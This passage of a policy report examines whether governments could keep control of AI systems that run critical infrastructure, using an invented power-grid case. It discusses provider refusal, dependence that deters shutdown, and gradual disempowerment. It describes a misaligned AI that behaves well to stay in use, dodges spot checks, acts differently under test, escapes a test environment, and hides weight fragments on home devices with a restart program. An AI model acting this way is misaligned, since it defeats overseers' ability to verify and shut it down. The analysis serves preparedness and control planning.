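| With steadier power stations as well | 2,400 | 50% | 100% |

In this example, Ridgeway needs both measures. Doubling the staff while running the grid as before would still leave 80 percent of the adjustments undone, and simplifying the work without adding staff would leave half undone. Doing both would cover all the adjustments, but the grid would cost more to run. Ridgeway would burn more fuel to keep power stations in reserve, might waste some wind power, and might have to ask factories to use less electricity at busy times.

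Doubling the staff would also be hard. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Ridgeway employs at least 168 dispatchers to keep 40 on duty, and would need at least 336 to keep 80 on duty. Without new hires, its existing dispatchers would each have to work 80 hours a week. In the United States, people who make these decisions on the high-voltage grid need a professional certificate, so the administrator could not fill the gap with soldiers. Retired dispatchers and staff from neighbouring grids might help, but they would first have to learn Ridgeway's network.

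The percentages count all adjustments equally, though some matter far more than others. If dispatchers dealt with the largest power stations first, their 10 percent might cover most of the electricity. But a steady rate of one adjustment every two minutes leaves no time to make a telephone call, correct a mistake or take a break. A real operator would have to practise to find its own figures.

The best fallback would probably be older software. CISA advises companies to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. The conventional programs that grid operators use to direct power stations could make many of the adjustments that people could not. Ridgeway would need to have kept its program, updated its map of the network, and retained someone who could operate the program.

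The administrator could have that program running by the end of the first week, at first without letting it control anything. Dispatchers would compare its instructions with the AI's, which would give officials an independent check on the AI and a backup. Later in the month, they could disconnect the AI for an hour in the middle of a mild night, when demand is low and there is plenty of reserve. If that went well, they could try again on a weekday afternoon.

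## Whether legal authority holds when the AI or its provider does not cooperate

In the invented Ridgeway Grid case, the AI's provider, Calder, helped the government from the first hour, and the AI did what officials asked. A real government could not count on cooperation from either the provider or the AI. Calder might refuse to hand over its administrator accounts, or keep its staff and computers in another country. The AI might break down, or work towards an aim that nobody gave it. The seizure order would still be valid in each case, but officials could lose some or all of their effective control.

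### Why seizure could be easier than with the miners

An AI model runs on computers, which need buildings, electricity and network connections. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power supplies. Police and soldiers can reach any of these inside their own country.

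*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports this argument with a mathematical model. In one computed example, a small group that controls what an AI depends on stays better off than it started until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI gives no weight to the group's interests. But a government can use this leverage only if it can find what the AI depends on and withstand the consequences of cutting it off. Gruetzemacher warns that a capable AI might have spread to consumer devices and other computers that officials could not easily target.

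Companies usually obey courts and regulators. Anthropic withdrew two models on the day the US government restricted them. The miners' union likewise called off its strike in 1946 after a judge fined it. A provider with offices, customers and bank accounts in the country has a lot to lose by refusing. Individual engineers have less to lose because they can resign, and the Defense Production Act does not let the president order them back to work.

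When the government held the coal mines in 1943, the miners went on strike. An AI model does not strike or need wages, and it may work for whoever holds the right credentials, which is an advantage for a government. However, developers train models to refuse some requests, and holding the credentials does not remove that training. The system also still depends on people to maintain it, and they can leave.

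Ridgeway depended on only 21 engineers who understood the AI or its connection to the grid. Paying each $1 million to stay for 90 days would cost $21 million, little compared with the cost of a long blackout. The same offer to 400,000 miners would have cost $400 billion. But each engineer is much harder to replace than a miner, so a few determined refusals could matter more.

A government may be able to do without the system for a while. Westminster Brief's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* reports that a speaker in a House of Commons debate recalled the 2025 power cuts across Spain and Portugal, which lasted ten hours. Both countries withstood them. A government prepared to accept an outage can resist a provider that threatens to cause one. But the Iberian blackout ended because engineers knew how to restart the grid. If nobody but the AI could restart a system, officials would not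 know how long they had to manage without it.

### Dependence as a bar to shutdown

A government may have the right to stop an AI but depend on it too much to use that right. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a loss of control that takes years, as important industries come to depend on AI, people lose their skills and oversight weakens. Nobody dares to order a shutdown, so control is lost without anyone disobeying an order. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher quoted in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose the ability to decide for themselves.

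Suppose an AI runs a national power grid and officials suspect it has a serious flaw. They think there is a 10 percent chance that leaving it on will cause $300 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $30 billion. Shutting it off would cause an outage that costs $2 billion a day.

| Time needed to restore power without the AI | Cost of the outage | Expected damage if the AI stays on | Cheaper choice |
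|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $40 billion | $30 billion | Leave it on |
| 5 days | $10 billion | $30 billion | Shut it down |

The government has the same legal powers in both rows, but in the second it also has a fallback good enough to make those powers useful. Gruetzemacher likewise expects leaders to be more willing to authorise a shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. A cautious government might shut the AI down in either row, since $300 billion of damage could include harm that money cannot repair.

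Dependence also gives a provider more bargaining power. If Calder knows that Ridgeway needs 20 days to replace its AI, Calder can demand a higher price or better terms. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a government order could suddenly cut businesses off from a model they rely on. It suggests that businesses keep a second system ready so they can switch to another model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the homeland security secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rules, but it would not fund backup systems.

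Staff need not lose the skills to work without AI. A regulator could require Ridgeway to disconnect its AI every month and check that dispatchers and older software can do the work without it. The main obstacle is cost, since a company that pays for spare staff and regular drills may lose business to one that does not.

Events could also move faster than the law. The bill gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have them notify a government agency within 24 hours so that it could coordinate an emergency response. In that time, Ridgeway's AI would make 288,000 adjustments. But dispatchers don't need a government order to disconnect their own AI, so legal delay matters most when the company refuses to act, cannot act alone, or does not know anything is wrong.

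### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Dependence on AI could also change whom a government serves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have answered to their people partly because they needed the people's cooperation. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and need most people to obey the law without constant force. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated troops has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

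The paper describes three ways AI could weaken this dependence. If AI produces most of the country's wealth, the state can tax AI profits and has less reason to invest in its citizens. If AI handles surveillance and operates weapons, the government relies less on police and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI drafts and interprets the law, people may struggle to understand or challenge it.

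Governments could come to depend on AI even if no AI seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states to hand work over to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do. Citizens might still vote, and politicians might still sign laws but rely on AI for advice about which ones to sign. A president could then have clear legal authority to seize a data centre but depend on AI to draft the order and report whether it had worked.

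The paper cites "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens, as evidence. The comparison is useful but does not show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Automation could make a seizure more effective while removing one of the restraints on how the government uses it. If the government can run a mine without miners, a strike cannot shut the mine down, and the miners have less leverage over the government. In 1946, miners won a welfare fund and a safety code because the country needed their coal.

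"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of human influence to AI. It suggests measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and strengthening democratic processes. It predicts that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them.

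### Replies to the argument

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the paper he is criticising treats technology as the main force behind social change and counts only the feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks it leaves out conflict and organised resistance, so society appears to slide into disaster with little opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can choose to walk through or not.

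Kulveit and colleagues say more about resistance than Jedlička suggests. They argue that it might fail because companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence politics and culture. They and Jedlička disagree mainly about how strong the resistance would be. Events in 2026 partly support Jedlička. The US government restricted two leading models in June, and a Democrat and a Republican proposed a shutdown law in July. But few people depended on those two models for electricity or water. Opposition will be more disruptive if people come to depend on AI for such services.

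Jedlička also argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. A government might therefore seize AI companies early, for fear that it will soon be unable to.

People might also keep their influence by owning property. Retired people live on savings and pensions, and everyone could in principle live on shares in AI companies. But property is useful only while someone enforces the owner's rights. In a podcast interview, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compared this position to that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet took little part in the new industrial wealth. He added that kings once held absolute power and became figureheads. These examples support his point that people can keep their formal position after losing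 power, although the kings lost their power to other people, and many aristocrats remained rich.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* accepts that laws could protect people after they have lost their leverage, if the laws still bind. That depends on how large a penalty the laws can impose compared with what the AI can produce. A fine of $20 million a day, the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act, would ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, but a company with revenue of $500 billion would lose about 1.5 percent of it and might pay rather than comply.

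Other replies are more sympathetic. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that AI would remove this constraint if it replaced human labour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* lists ways people can apply pressure, including strikes, rebellions, votes and simply not being around to do the work.

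*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI has power that comes from neither law nor the state, and that this power is already weakening both. That is hard to reconcile with how quickly Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department in June 2026. The argument is more convincing as a warning about systems that a government cannot switch off without unacceptable consequences.

### Four cases of non-cooperation

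The problems a government would face depend on who or what is not cooperating. The table lists the conditions of effective control most likely to fail in each case.

| Case | What fails | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider refuses | Access and know-how, followed by continuity | A tested spare system, people trained to run it, and court penalties |
| The provider is abroad | Access and continuity | A copy inside the country, an agreement with the other government, or a second supplier |
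| The AI malfunctions | Continuity, and verification if the fault goes unnoticed | Independent alarms, automatic cut-offs and a working fallback |
| The AI is misaligned | Verification, and possibly access | Independent instruments, physical switches and a clean replacement |

### When the provider refuses

Suppose Calder opposes the war and refuses to help the administrator. It might keep its current model running but withhold passwords and updates. The grid would still work, giving the government time to go to court. If Calder disobeyed a court order, a judge could fine it for each day it refused.

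However, if Calder switched the model off, the fines would come too late. A judge might act within a day, but Ridgeway would need a replacement within minutes. The government could restore access from a complete copy of the system kept at a guarded site. Ridgeway's contract could require Calder to deposit every new version there, along with the passwords and manuals, and allow their release if Calder stopped the service.

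A copy of the model would not replace Calder's know-how unless people outside the company had practised using it. They would also need another source of updates. The government could turn to one of Calder's competitors, but replacing a model takes time. In February 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, even though other companies were eager to supply the Pentagon.

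### When the provider is abroad

If Calder's computers and staff were in another country, officials could not enter its data centre or arrest its managers. The Dutch government had this problem with Nexperia's plant in China, which stopped taking instructions from the Netherlands. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary investigate outside the United States, but only "consistent with applicable law", so American officials would often need the other country's help.

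The June 2026 order cut off users in countries allied with America from Anthropic's models without warning, although their own governments had not decided to do so. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a paper by Andrew Rogoyski and Alan Woodward, who call this risk the "foreign kill switch". They recommend running advanced models on computers inside Britain and negotiating guarantees of access between governments, instead of relying on commercial contracts.

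A local copy of the AI model would help most in the first weeks, since nobody abroad could switch it off. But the foreign provider would have to agree to supply the copy, and could still withhold updates. A guarantee between governments might cover updates too, though the other government could break it in a crisis, when Britain would need it most.

Britain could also keep an open-weight model in reserve, but many of the best are Chinese. Rogoyski and Woodward note that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Americans' use of Chinese open models. If Washington asked its allies to do the same, it would influence both Britain's main supply and its fallback. But a government that cuts off its allies can lose them as customers. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States might have denied it the GPS signal.

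The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* reports that Britain hosts a lot of AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it to depend on in a crisis. A House of Commons committee has also warned that Britain may not be able to rely even on its allies for technology.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in September 2025 that the government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. This claim is too strong for a catastrophe, because ministers could make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, but it is fairer for a smaller incident that does not meet the Act's tests. TIME reports that the think tank wants officials to be able to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models. Those powers could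 help Britain block public access to a dangerous foreign model, but they could not make a foreign company keep a useful one running.

### When the AI malfunctions

In a malfunction, the provider usually wants to help and nobody challenges the government's authority. Suppose an update makes Ridgeway's AI misread a sensor and charge thousands of batteries just as demand peaks. Taking possession of the company would help little, because its engineers are already trying to fix the fault. The government could help more by lending staff or suspending a rule, such as a pollution limit on backup generators.

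The danger is that nobody notices a failure in time, which a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 calls "passive" loss of control. It can happen because an AI's decisions are too fast or complex to supervise, or because people trust automated decisions too readily.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents of this kind. These are automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. They suit problems that stop once the systems are separated. For example, if two companies' AIs are driving up the price of electricity by reacting to each other's bids, cutting the link between them may be enough.

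He adds that if the circuit breaker fails, it should disconnect the AI by default. For a power grid, this is safe only if conventional software or dispatchers take over immediately. Ridgeway would therefore need to test the cut-off and the fallback together. He also suggests that systems restart in a limited "safe mode" after an incident and stay in it until engineers have confirmed that the problem is gone.

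In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies build AI into complex systems. If so, fallbacks would be useful far more often than powers of seizure, which governments invoke only occasionally.

### When the AI is misaligned

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It might run a power grid well for months to stay in use, and obey every instruction that officials are likely to check. The administrator would seem to have effective control until an order conflicted with the AI's aims.

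Spot checks would offer little protection. Suppose ten of the 288,000 adjustments Ridgeway's AI makes each day serve the AI's own aim. If officials checked 100 adjustments at random each day and could recognise a bad one, they would have about a 0.35 percent chance of finding one on a given day and about a 10 percent chance over a month. If the AI could predict which adjustments they would check, they might never find a bad one. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so good test results offer only limited reassurance.

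Officials could do better by comparing every adjustment with the output of an older program and with readings from meters that the AI cannot alter. They would still have to tell a harmful adjustment from one that differs for good reason. It would be safer to make the worst outcomes physically impossible, for example with a mechanical limit on a valve, which works whatever commands the AI sends.

Access could fail too, if the AI had gained passwords or copied itself elsewhere. Gruetzemacher recommends responding to a hostile AI in stages:

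- **Class 0:** Officials watch the AI more closely, isolate particular systems or shut down a single data centre.
- **Class 1:** They shut down groups of data centres, disconnect parts of the network or disable robots.
- **Class 2:** They shut off power and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Each measure would stay in place until officials confirmed that the threat was gone, because a hidden copy of the AI could otherwise start up again. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI storing pieces of its weights on many home devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when restrictions ease. This would require access to very many devices, and the AI would run slowly. The surest remedy would be to replace the affected computers and network equipment, but he doubts that governments would pay for that unless the damage had been close to existential.

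The last stage could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Officials would want to be very sure before ordering it, but Gruetzemacher doubts they could become so quickly. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines other extreme measures, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, as well as specialised AI tools for countering the rogue system. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer found a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult, and the AI tools are still hypothetical.

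No misaligned AI is publicly known to have kept control of infrastructure against a government's wishes. The Lords Library briefing reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. Six months later, OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI contained the incident. The incident is much stronger evidence that a model can cross its developer's limits than that it would secretly pursue a long-term aim.

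### Planning for a loss of control

In 2025 the research organisation RAND ran four two-hour exercises to find out how American officials would respond to a rogue AI (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council.

The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

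Participants struggled most to decide how to respond before they knew who was to blame. They wanted to prepare for war if China had attacked, but if an AI had acted alone they wanted China's help to secure networks and stop it spreading, and they could not easily do both. A president with clear powers over American data centres might therefore hesitate to use those powers, or use them against the wrong target.

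Participants also doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and which were most vulnerable, and they would need help from the manufacturers, some of which were abroad. Participants noted that most AI expertise was in private companies. They wanted a list of infrastructure to disconnect first, and some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines.

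These exercises are useful evidence of what experienced people think the government lacks. They cannot show how likely such an attack is, and their designers assumed from the start that the AI would spread widely. But some of the proposed measures, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and preparing to isolate compromised data centres, would help no matter who was responsible for an attack.

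*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a separate RAND study commissioned by the British government, found that governments and companies have no common way of analysing loss-of-control risks and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. They recommend agreed warning signs, regular training exercises, and protection for employees who report dangers.

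Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. In February 2026 a British minister confirmed that the technology department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes one scenario in which AI systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical systems after 2029. In China, a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025 (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025).

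International planning is harder because the main countries disagree. Chatham House (2026) considers coordination nearly impossible at present and urges states and companies to prepare for a crisis that might make it possible. But waiting for a crisis would be risky if the response depended on another country's data centres. Two governments could agree beforehand on whom to call, what evidence to share and which systems each would disconnect, even if they agreed on little else about AI.
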